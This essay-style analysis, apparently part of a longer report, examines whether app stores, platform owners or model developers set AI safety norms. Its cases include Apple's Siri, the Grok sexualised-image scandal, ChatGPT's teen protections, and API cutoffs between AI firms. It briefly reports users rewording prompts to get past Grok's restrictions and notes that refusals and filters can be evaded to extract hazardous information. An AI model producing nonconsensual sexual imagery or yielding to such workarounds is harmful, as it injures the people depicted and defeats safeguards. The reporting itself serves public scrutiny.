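Apple's (2025) developer agreement lets app makers fine-tune the model with an adapter, a small trained add-on, but only for purposes that the acceptable-use requirements permit. App makers must also keep their adapters compatible with the current version of the model, even when Apple changes it.

More generally, Apple forbids developers to use its software or services for crime, to promote violence or terrorism, or to distribute material that sexually exploits children. It can limit or withdraw its services at any time without notice. AppleMagazine reports that the 2026 revision of the agreement gathered the AI terms into their own subsection and updated the requirements for the framework.

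App makers have little say when they think a rule is wrong. In a 2025 thread on Apple's developer forum, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, an app maker complained that the guardrails rejected mainstream political news, including Politico articles, and any article about someone dying. An Apple engineer replied that the team responsible was investigating. The health app whose prompts about diabetes stopped working in an iOS 27 beta had a similar problem a year later. These individual complaints don't show how often the filters go wrong, but in both cases the app maker depended on Apple to fix the problem.

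Apple also chooses which developers get its stronger models. In another thread, *I did well on iOS a decade ago*, an Apple engineer explained that any developer can use the on-device model, but only those who meet certain criteria can use the server models. Apps with more than two million first-time downloads did not qualify, even if they had taken many years to reach that number.

App makers who dislike these terms can use a different model. Willison describes Apple tools for converting outside models to run on Apple hardware, and an app can also send requests to a developer's servers, as ChatGPT's app does. The framework's requirements don't cover such apps, but the App Store's rules do. App makers therefore accept Apple's acceptable-use rules mainly because its model is convenient and already on the phone. They cannot replace the model behind Siri this way.

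### Hidden code for other assistants

Apple has at least prepared to allow other developers' models in Siri. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a feature called Extensions would let users choose any AI service that supported it. Apple then left Extensions out of its June developer conference keynote. The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri* suggests that the likely reasons were Apple's dispute with the EU, the threat of a lawsuit from OpenAI and a wish to present the new Siri on its own merits. Apple has not confirmed any of these.

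In September a programmer known as "pdfu" demonstrated two unpublished mechanisms in iOS 27 and its Mac equivalent. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) describes Model Delegation, which makes Claude available inside Siri just as ChatGPT is now. According to *Siri-Unterbau* (Nicolas, 2026), Claude interpreted the programmer's request for a reminder and handed it back to Siri, which created the reminder. Claude produced a spreadsheet file by itself, which Siri couldn't do. Under this arrangement, Anthropic's rules would govern what Claude says, and Apple would keep control over actions on the phone.

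The other mechanism replaces the server model behind Siri. In the demonstration, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 received Apple's instructions for planning tasks and a list of the tools available on the device. It could then trigger actions, and the results it received could include personal data. Siri still presented the answer in its own window and voice.

A user might then hear Siri refuse a request because of a rule OpenAI had trained into its model. Apple could keep its instructions, permissions and possibly its filters, but it would no longer do the post-training itself. Apple would probably want strong contractual safeguards before opening that mechanism to outsiders, especially because personal data is involved.

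Users could not choose either option when iOS 27 came out. TechSpot's *A hidden feature suggests Apple might let you replace Siri* (2026) noted in mid-September that the feature was unavailable, and Nicolas found only ChatGPT in the Mac's menu of assistants.

A later change, easily confused with this one, lets Siri carry out tasks in other firms' apps but doesn't replace Siri with another model. Hardy (2026), in *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta*, reports that developers could begin connecting their apps to Siri in November, and Levytam (2026), in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*, adds that Apple will accept such apps in its store from the spring. iOS 27.3 was still in testing on 1 December, according to MacDailyNews' *What’s new in Apple’s third betas of iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3* (2026), and there was no sign that Apple had released the hidden mechanisms.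 TechSpot expects EU competition law to force Apple to release them, but Constantin points out that the EU has not yet designated any virtual assistant for regulation under that law.

The code may matter even if Apple never releases it. If Siri can run on GPT-5.6 with few changes, it can run without Google, which would strengthen Apple's position when the two firms next negotiate. This is an inference from one programmer's demonstration, and serving every iPhone user would require much more than a working demonstration.

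### What Apple inherits from Google

How much of Google's influence remains in Siri depends on what "based on" means in practice, and the two companies have not explained it. There are at least three possibilities:

- Apple may have started from the parameters of a Gemini model and trained them further. Its models would then begin with Gemini's knowledge, habits and blind spots.
- Apple may have trained smaller models to imitate Gemini's answers, a method called distillation. Those models would learn whatever Google's choices had put into the answers, including refusals.
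- Apple may have used Gemini's design and training methods with its own choice of data. It would then inherit much less.

The methods can be combined, and a 3-billion-parameter model for a phone may well have been developed differently from the large model in Google's cloud.

Post-training can undo much of what a model inherits. Microsoft and Perplexity removed nearly all of R1's political refusals, and Apple has presumably had more help from Google than they had from DeepSeek. But Microsoft and Perplexity knew which refusals to look for, because R1's censorship was notorious. Apple can retrain only the behaviour its testers find. If Gemini tends to give poor advice about some rare illness, Apple's models may do the same, and neither company might realise until users complain.

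Pretraining is harder to revise than post-training. It determines most of what a model knows, and Apple would lose the main benefit of the deal if it had to redo it. Apple says its training data includes public, licensed, open-source and synthetic data, as well as data from dedicated studies. It does not say whether this list covers the data used to train Gemini, or whether Google let Apple inspect that data.

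Google's choices about training data matter most for dangerous capabilities. If Google left some hazardous biology out of Gemini's training data, Apple benefits from a safeguard it did not design. If Google left it in, Apple can train its models to refuse such questions and filter the answers, but someone who gets past both may still be able to extract the information. Microsoft's version of R1, for example, still helped with many cybercrime requests after safety training. The concern is greatest for AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the strongest of the five models, and much smaller for the ones that fit on a phone.

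However, Apple sets Siri's norms for everyday content and data. It can rewrite Siri's instructions, retrain its models and change its filters, and nothing public suggests that it needs Google's consent. Google can't monitor the traffic for violations. It probably couldn't withdraw the models already on people's phones either, although the contract is secret and may limit what Apple can do with them.

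The Apple deals can't show who would win a disagreement over safety norms. Apple has had no public dispute with OpenAI or Google over a content rule, and its known preferences are mostly for stricter rules, which it can impose alone. A better test would be if Apple asked for something that Google considered unsafe. Google would be in the strongest position when Apple wanted the next generation of Gemini, because refusing to supply a new model is much easier than controlling one that Apple already has.

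## Grok's sexualised images and the app stores

In January 2026, Apple clashed with Elon Musk's company xAI over sexualised images produced by its chatbot, Grok, which was available in the App Store. People could use Grok in its own app, on the web or inside X, the social network Musk also owns. X was therefore a friendly distributor for xAI, but on phones both apps depended on Apple's and Google's stores. Both stores already prohibited such images, so the episode tests whether a distributor will enforce its own rules against a powerful supplier.

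### Millions of images in under two weeks

On 29 December 2025 X gave users a feature for altering photos of real people, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users typed requests such as "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes", according to an AFP report on LexisNexis. Grok's account then posted the result publicly on X. The person in the photo did not have to agree or even know.

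The developer's own safeguards were weak. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. None of the three annual risk reports X had filed under the Act mentioned Grok.

The New York Times (2026) estimated conservatively that at least 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or 41%, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images of men, women and children in 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had made, classified them with the help of AI, counted 12,995 as sexualised and scaled that share up to the full 4.6 million.

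CCDH's estimate of about 23,000 images of children is less precise, because the same scaling implies that the sample contained only about 100 such images. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH also did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine consent. Some of the three million may therefore show adults who asked for edits of their own pictures.

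UltraViolet's open letter, *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women's Rights Organizations* (2026), cites two other estimates. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day. Copyleaks, a content analysis firm, estimated roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute. CCDH's total works out at about 190 sexualised images a minute. The estimates probably differ so much because of what each one counted and how much of X it covered.

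### What the stores prohibited

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* ban "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and anything "just plain creepy". Apps that carry users' content must filter objectionable material and let people report it. Apple may remove an app without notice if people end up using it mainly for pornography or for objectifying real people. The rules leave Apple plenty of discretion, and it explains where it draws the line with a Supreme Court justice's phrase, "I'll know it when I see it". The guidelines don't mention AI undressing tools by name.

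Google's rules are more specific. Its *AI-Generated Content* policy requires app makers to prevent their AI from generating prohibited material, such as content that facilitates child abuse, and to let users report offensive output inside the app. The Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* points out that Google also bans apps that claim to undress people, even as a prank.

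Apple revised the wording of its rules after the scandal. MacTech's *Apple updates its App Review Guidelines with expanded list of apps* (2026) reported in early February that Apple had lengthened the list of apps it may remove without notice. By June, according to ConductAtlas (2026), Apple also required app makers to take down user content that broke its rules or face penalties up to removal of the app. Apple had already threatened to remove Grok under the old rules, so it did not need either change to act.

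### January 2026 in order

| Date | xAI and X | Governments, campaigners and stores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 December 2025 | X launches the photo-editing feature | |
| 5 January 2026 | | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January |
| 8–9 January | X limits image generation in replies to paying users | Three US senators ask Apple and Google to remove both apps |
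| 12 January | | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X adds technical limits on undressing real people | 28 organisations ask Google to remove both apps |
| By 22 January | | Several countries have banned Grok, Indonesia first |
| By 30 January | xAI has revised the Grok app more than once | Apple has rejected updates, threatened removal and then approved both apps |

X's first limit left large gaps. MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026) reported on 9 January that the image tools still worked for paying subscribers, in X's Grok tab and in the standalone app. Senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján wanted both apps removed from the stores at least until an investigation had finished, and asked for a written answer by 23 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States Senators sent letter to Apple and Google*.

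Apple said nothing publicly. Its role became known in April, when NBC News obtained the letter Apple had sent the senators on 30 January. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* quotes much of it. Apple had contacted the X and Grok teams after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage, found both apps in violation and demanded a plan for better moderation. It rejected the first update to Grok because the changes "didn't go far enough". Apple then accepted a revised version of X but rejected Grok's revision and warned that it could remove the app. After further changes, it approved Grok as "substantially improved".

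Google kept both apps in its store too. According to The Record's *Lawmakers call on app stores to remove Grok, X*, Google gave no comment when asked about the senators' demand. There is no public account of Google rejecting an update, warning xAI or replying to the senators. It may have done some of this in private. Apple looked equally inactive until someone leaked its letter.

### Whether Apple's threat caused the changes

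MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* calls Apple "the instigator of the changes", which is more than the evidence supports. The published parts of Apple's letter give no dates for the individual steps, and Apple was writing to senators who had accused it of doing nothing, so it had a reason to emphasise its role.

Mann (2026) reported in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* that Ofcom had contacted X by 5 January. X introduced its first limit around Ofcom's deadline. The senators' letter can hardly explain that limit, because MacRumors' report on the letter already described the limit. Apple may or may not have contacted X before then.

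The limits of 14 January also look more like a response to governments than to Apple. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X promised to stop Grok undressing images of real people in places where this is illegal. Apple's ban on such content doesn't depend on local law, so a company trying only to satisfy Apple would have had little reason to limit its promise to those places. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, and could ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

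X has since shown that it will change its product before a regulator reaches a finding. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that staff found accounts without age verification could sometimes see pornography on X. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. The flaw was not directly related to Grok.

The case for Apple's influence is stronger for the standalone Grok app. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, Ofcom could not investigate that service for producing illegal images, because the UK's Online Safety Act doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes in a private exchange. Apple held back the Grok app after accepting X's. Apple then demanded further changes, and xAI made them. But xAI also faced other pressure, since some countries had blocked Grok itself and California's attorney general had opened an investigation.

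It would help to know whether xAI tightened restrictions in the iPhone app before the Android and web versions. Apple was probably the cause if it did, but a simultaneous change would be weak evidence either way, because xAI generates the images on its own servers and one fix there can satisfy both Apple and a regulator. On the public evidence, Apple probably forced some of the later changes to the standalone app, while governments and bad publicity probably account for more of the changes on X.

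### Whether the fixes held

The number of images fell greatly, but xAI did not stop Grok from making them. Engadget reported in *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still open it.

In April NBC News documented dozens of new nonconsensual sexualised images from the previous month. Some users had found prompts that got around the restrictions and put women in towels, sports bras or skintight costumes. X replied that it "strictly prohibits" undressing real people. It also said that xAI monitors use continuously and often updates its models and filters. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were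 still on the platform.

Apple's enforcement method is badly suited to this kind of fault. Its reviewers approve a particular version of an app, but Grok's behaviour depends on a model and filters that xAI can change on its servers at any time, and on prompts that users keep rewording. The reviewers could only try some prompts and judge whether Grok had improved enough.

Regulators have been slower still to reach decisions. Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content in October 2026 and had made no findings by then. The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in early December, when Vergnolle argued that failing to enforce the law on images of child abuse would bode badly for enforcement against less clear-cut harms. From 2 December the EU also bans AI systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such images (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’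 apps*, 2026).

### Why neither store removed the apps

Neither Apple nor Google has explained its decision, but one likely reason is that they wanted to avoid a public fight with Musk, who owns a large social network and has influential allies. Such a fight could draw in the US government. After the European Commission fined X €120 million over other breaches, the US Justice Department backed X's court challenge (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The department did so in September, too late to have influenced Apple in January, but Apple could easily have foreseen something similar.

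In *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, a press release from Senator Wyden's office, the senators pointed out that Apple and Google had promptly removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. The senators are Democrats criticising a Republican administration, and the apps were very different, but the comparison suggests that the stores can act quickly when inaction looks worse for them than removal.

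Apple faced legal risk whether it removed Grok or not. X and xAI were already suing it over its deal with OpenAI, and Leeman's *Apple Threatened to Drop Elon Musk’s Grok From App Store* notes that they accused Apple of delaying its reviews of Grok, which Apple denies. Removing Grok would have given them a new example to cite. But the senators warned that leaving it up would undermine Apple's and Google's claims in court that their stores are safer than downloading apps directly.

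A private threat reduced both risks, because Apple could show that it had enforced its rules without banning a competitor of its partner OpenAI. The accusation was still politically useful to Apple's critics. In April the conservative group America First Legal asked Congress, in its *Request for Investigation into Apple and OpenAI’s Anticompetitive Conduct* (2026), to examine the two companies' conduct as a threat to competition and free speech.

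Removing the apps would also have achieved less than it appears to, because people who already had them could have kept using them, and anyone could have opened Grok or X in a browser. Removing only the Grok app would have left the tool inside X, where most of the public harm occurred, while removing X would have stopped new users with no interest in Grok from installing a social network's app. With App Tracking Transparency, by contrast, Apple changed the operating system for every app at once and never had to single out Meta for removal.

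### Small apps that nobody was afraid of

These reasons apply to Musk's companies, but they don't fully explain why the stores were lenient. Two investigations by the Tech Transparency Project (TTP) in 2026 show that the stores also weren't strict with obscure developers that had no lawyers or allies in Washington.

In January TTP searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress", and also tested apps from a list that CNBC supplied. It uploaded AI-generated pictures of fictional women and used only the apps' free features. It found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could show a clothed woman nude or barely dressed. Of these, 38 were in both stores, so there were 64 different apps. Apple rated one of them, DreamFace, suitable for children aged nine and over. Its developer's terms prohibited sexually explicit content, but the app produced a topless video on request.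 Grok was the first unpaid result when TTP searched Apple's store for "nudify".

The apps had 705 million downloads and had earned $117 million. The download figure overstates the problem, because many were general tools for editing photos or swapping faces, and most users may never have used them to undress anyone. The stores take up to 30% of revenue, so Apple and Google together earned at most about $35 million from these apps. That is very little for either company, so lack of effort in checking is a more convincing explanation than greed for why the stores carried the apps.

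Apple and Google acted after reporters and TTP contacted them. Apple said it had removed 28 apps (TTP counted 27), and Google removed 31. Apple had earlier removed three other apps only after 404 Media sent it links to the apps and their advertisements.

TTP repeated the exercise in April and reported that the stores were still approving such apps. It tested the top ten results for several searches, and roughly 40% of the apps could render women nude or scantily clad, according to 404 Media. The stores also helped people find these apps through advertisements in the search results and automatic suggestions that led to more of them, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026). IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reports that Apple removed 15 apps and Google seven after TTP's report, and that 31 of the apps TTP identified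 were rated suitable for minors.

The two audits used different methods, so they can't show whether the stores improved between January and April. They do show that a small watchdog could repeatedly find prohibited apps using the stores' own search. Reviewers can't anticipate every prompt, but they can search for "nudify" without special expertise.

On 1 April Senator Jon Ossoff wrote to both companies about the problem. In his letter to Apple, Ossoff (2026) asked how many people the company employs to find such apps, how many apps it had found through its own processes and what it did about them. He also asked about apps that let people log in with an Apple account, which Apple could cut off even if they were never in its store. The answers would show how often Apple catches an app before a journalist does, which outside audits cannot measure.

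This fits the earlier prediction about harm to outsiders. The women and children in the pictures are not customers of the app and have no contract with the store. Enforcement came mostly after publicity made their injury a problem for Apple and Google.

### Having a veto and using it

For the first days of the scandal, xAI's permissive rule applied even on hundreds of millions of phones whose app stores prohibited the resulting images. Apple and Google are better described as having a veto over the norm than as setting it, since xAI's rule stood until someone made the company change it. A supporter of the thesis that channel owners set the norms could reply that the rule applied only because Apple and Google tolerated it. But if tolerating a rule counts as setting it, no case could count against the thesis.

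Apple's later rejections show that a distributor can get results without carrying out its threat, at least while the supplier believes it might. But Apple never asked for more than it eventually accepted, so the rejections don't show that it could have obtained full compliance. When NBC News found in April that Grok was still producing sexualised images of real women, Apple gave no public sign of renewing its threat. xAI could reasonably conclude that Apple would only require Grok to be "substantially improved", a much looser standard than the one in Apple's guidelines.

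## ChatGPT as a channel owned by its developer

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and owns the website and apps people use to reach it. It could apply its rules to a mass audience without needing a phone maker or office-software company to agree. That makes ChatGPT the hardest case for the thesis that channel owners, rather than model developers, set safety norms.

ChatGPT launched as a website in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, months before OpenAI released a phone app. OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computing power, but it attracted users itself. Apple must approve an app before iPhone owners can install it, whereas a website needs little more than a domain name and a free certificate.

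### Whether bundling has closed the gap

Companies with large existing audiences have since put their own assistants in front of them.

| Assistant | Users | Date of figure | Where people find it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Over 1.2 billion a week | December 2026 | Its own website and apps |
| Gemini app | 1 billion a month | October 2026 | Its own app and website, promoted through Google's other products |
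| AI Mode | Over 1 billion a month | July 2026 | Google Search |
| Meta AI | 1 billion a month | May 2025 | WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and its own app |
| Microsoft's Copilots | 150 million a month | October 2025 | Windows, Office and other Microsoft products |

The ChatGPT figure comes from OpenAI via Bloomberg and DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which also reports more than 100 million paying users. The figure doesn't separate website use from app use. Integrations in other firms' products seem to matter much less, since OpenAI called ChatGPT's results in Siri disappointing. The Gemini figure is from *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026), and the one for AI Mode, a chatbot-style version of Google Search, is from Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. Meta and Microsoft announced their figures more than a year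 ago, so both may be well out of date.

Fortune (2026) cites estimates by the analytics firm Apptopia that ChatGPT's share of chatbot app use fell from 69.1% to 45.3% between January 2025 and January 2026, while the share of Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. Bundling by Google can't account for all of ChatGPT's loss, because Gemini gained less than half of that share and the rest went to other rivals, including Grok.

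ChatGPT has kept growing at about Gemini's pace. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* reports that it had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so it gained about 400 million in the following year. Gemini's app gained 350 million monthly users in the same period. Weekly counts leave out people who use ChatGPT only once a month, so its lead is larger than the table suggests. But Google is still far ahead in search, with ChatGPT handling about a fifth as many search-type queries, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿，搜索量达谷歌五分之一*.

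My reading of Apptopia's numbers and OpenAI's would be too neat if it treated them as one series, because they count different things. 

Apptopia estimates shares of app use, while OpenAI counts people, including those who use the website. Together, the two measures suggest that bundling has narrowed the gap but not closed it. Copilot's figure also shows that being built into Windows and Office does not guarantee an audience as large as ChatGPT's.

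### Protections for teenagers

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. On 2 September it promised parental controls within a month, and it introduced them on 29 September.

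State attorneys general were pressing the company at the same time. On 25 August, 44 of them warned that they would hold AI firms responsible for harm to children. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also wrote to OpenAI on 5 September about the deaths of users. These two had unusual bargaining power because OpenAI's non-profit parent needed them not to object to its plan to restructure the business. OpenAI announced its age-prediction system on 16 September, hours before Raine's father testified to a Senate committee.

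The letter of 5 September can't have prompted the parental controls, because OpenAI had already promised them. The letter, the lawsuit and the hearing may all have contributed to the age-prediction plan. Apple and Google played no visible part. This fits the earlier prediction that norms protecting outsiders tighten after lawsuits and public anger, whoever owns the channel. The legal pressure has continued, and by March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths and listed the suits among the main risks to its business, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

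ChatGPT for Teens followed on 18 August 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). It has tighter limits on self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content, and OpenAI bars it from suggesting that it has feelings for the user. Parents with linked accounts can now receive alerts about eating disorders too, although they still can't read the conversations. The technology writer Elgan argues that this proves OpenAI can switch off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults (2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). His claim about motive goes beyond the evidence, but he is right that OpenAI makes the choice.

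The teen version of ChatGPT has fallen short of the safety norms OpenAI announced for it. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested it and called it an unacceptable risk in October. The group found failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Some promised guardrails did not work as OpenAI had described (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

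Age prediction is another weak point. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and that about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, about 12 million of them would miss the teen protections. OpenAI may have improved the system since.

In November 2026 OpenAI added warnings to ChatGPT for users who try to obtain material that sexualises children. It now also suspends their accounts for 24 hours and can permanently ban repeat offenders. OpenAI can't warn or suspend people who use another company's product, but it is giving selected firms free access to a classifier that flags abusive images, which they can choose whether to use. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that in early tests the classifier flagged 48% fewer images while catching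 the same number of abusive ones.

### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had begun to loosen its rules on sexual content before the lawsuits. In February 2025, according to Fortune (2025), it revised the Model Spec to permit written erotica in some contexts. That October, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. Critics included the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

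OpenAI then moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it delayed the feature again to work on higher priorities, but reportedly still intended to release it. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

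Several groups and problems stood in the way, and the evidence for their influence varies:

- **Investors** reportedly asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with little commercial upside. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that their criticism and internal resistance were decisive.
- **Staff** questioned whether the feature suited OpenAI's mission. Engineers also found that models trained on sexual material sometimes produced illegal scenarios, which were hard to filter out.
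- **Advisers** had less effect. All eight members of OpenAI's council on wellbeing opposed the plan, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, because they feared emotional dependence and expected minors to get in. OpenAI went on developing it.
- **Public criticism** began within days of the announcement, but the plan survived for another five months.
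- **Store rules** do not feature in the press accounts of the decision. OpenAI may still have taken Apple's ban on sexual material into account, perhaps by limiting the feature to text. But Grok already had a "Spicy" mode and a flirtatious companion, so OpenAI had some reason to expect leniency.

Investors and staff therefore probably had the most influence, although this conclusion relies largely on the Financial Times' unnamed sources. OpenAI itself said it wanted to research the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment first.

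OpenAI made a more consequential decision of this kind in September 2026, when it chose not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. With Bing, OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft to slow down, but Microsoft launched anyway.

A supporter of the thesis could reply that OpenAI sets ChatGPT's norms because it owns the channel, not because it trains the model. This is partly right. The teen protections, for instance, need account data that OpenAI mostly lacks when its model answers through Siri. But a supporter who makes this reply can no longer claim that developers must accept the rules of established platforms, because a developer can also build its own channel. Once it has one, the thesis and the rival view predict the same outcome.

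### OpenAI's rules for other firms' apps

In October 2025 OpenAI began letting other companies run apps inside ChatGPT, so that a user could look for a hotel on Booking.com or make a design in Canva without leaving the conversation. It opened submissions to more developers that December. Its guidelines at the time required apps to be suitable for users aged 13 and over, to collect only the data they needed, and not to try to reconstruct the rest of a user's conversation. OpenAI reviews the apps before listing them.

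OpenAI's position towards these companies is much like Apple's towards OpenAI. OpenAI controls access to the audience and to the data in the conversation, even when another firm supplies the service, and it can set content rules for that firm. Roth notes in *OpenAI to Allow Erotica Content on ChatGPT for Verified Adult Users* that OpenAI hinted in October 2025 that it would allow "mature" apps once suitable age checks were in place. An app maker with a good age check of its own would still have to wait for OpenAI to allow such apps.

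### Cutting off a competitor

Model developers have a second kind of gatekeeping power, because many apps outside ChatGPT depend on their models. The clearest example involves Anthropic and Windsurf, a coding-software start-up that relied heavily on Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf, with less than a week's notice, that it would cut off the start-up's direct access to several Claude models.

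Anthropic first attributed this to limited capacity. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan then said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also sold a competing coding tool, Claude Code. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, reports that some frustrated users left Windsurf. OpenAI's purchase fell through, partly because Windsurf worried about Microsoft's rights, and another company bought the start-up. By November, Windsurf's default model was again based on Claude.

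Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 and xAI's in January 2026. xAI had been using Claude through the coding tool Cursor, so Anthropic was in effect refusing service to a customer of its own customer.

Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) argues that all the major developers have policies that let them cut off app makers that compete with them. The terms it quotes fully support this only for Anthropic, which bars customers from using its services to build "a competing product or service". The clauses it quotes from Google and OpenAI ban developing competing models but do not mention apps. Either company could still find another reason to end a contract.

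A refusal hurts a customer most when it has no other supplier. Brookings points out that a coding start-up can switch to another leading model or to a cheap Chinese open-weight one. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received almost 90% of business spending on models at the end of 2025, so an app maker could be in trouble if all three refused to serve it.

### Non-discrimination and unsafe customers

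Ramzanali and Rajan propose a US law modelled on the rules for telephone companies. A model provider could not unreasonably discriminate between similar customers in price, speed or access, and this rule would also cover its own apps. The provider could not use a customer's confidential business information to compete with that customer, charge customers for switching models or give affiliated firms priority when computing capacity is scarce. It would have to publish its policies on refusing service. Brookings endorses the general rule but rejects a ban on developers making apps, because developers have useful skills. Ramzanali and Wheeler repeat the call in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026).

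The obvious objection to a duty to serve everyone is that a developer must be able to refuse unsafe customers. It enforces its usage policy by threatening to end access, and the duty would weaken that threat. Ramzanali and Rajan accept part of this objection. They call it legitimate to refuse terrorists or slow down spammers, and their proposal makes exceptions for foreign adversaries, illegal activity, fraud and security risks. The draft's clause on malicious activity needs rewording, because it literally means only that providers need not protect against such activity, while Ramzanali and Rajan clearly intend to let them do so.

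Lawful but dangerous customers are harder to deal with. Suppose a company wants to sell a companion app to lonely teenagers and has no plan for users who mention suicide. It may be breaking no law and isn't committing fraud. A developer could argue that this company is not "similarly situated" to one with proper safeguards, or that refusing it is reasonable. A court or regulator would then decide whether the argument holds, so the developer would no longer make the final decision about its own safety rule.

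That may be acceptable for rules that the developer publishes in advance and applies to its own apps. OpenAI could easily defend a requirement for crisis support if ChatGPT met it too. A safety objection that first appears when a customer is about to join a rival deserves more suspicion, and Anthropic's changing explanation in the Windsurf case shows why outsiders should not just accept the first reason given. New dangers that no published rule covers would be harder to handle. A developer may need to cut off access within hours, before anyone can review the decision, so a workable law would have to let it act first and justify itself afterwards.

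The proposal would also leave much of OpenAI's power over ChatGPT intact, because it protects customers who buy access to a model, while a hotel site that wants a place inside ChatGPT mainly wants access to its users. Brookings thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law and that existing US antitrust law offers little help, because even a monopolist may often refuse to deal with competitors. Ramzanali and Wheeler note that the EU's Digital Markets Act already bans similar conduct by large platforms, but the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

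## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human in control. The dispute tests what happens to a rule that a developer won't give up for any amount of money. The department was also a far more powerful customer than Windsurf, with powers that no phone maker or cloud company has.

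### How Claude reached the military

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments. In March 2025 the Pentagon moved to Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, which it accessed through platforms run by Anthropic's partners, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). That July, Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million.

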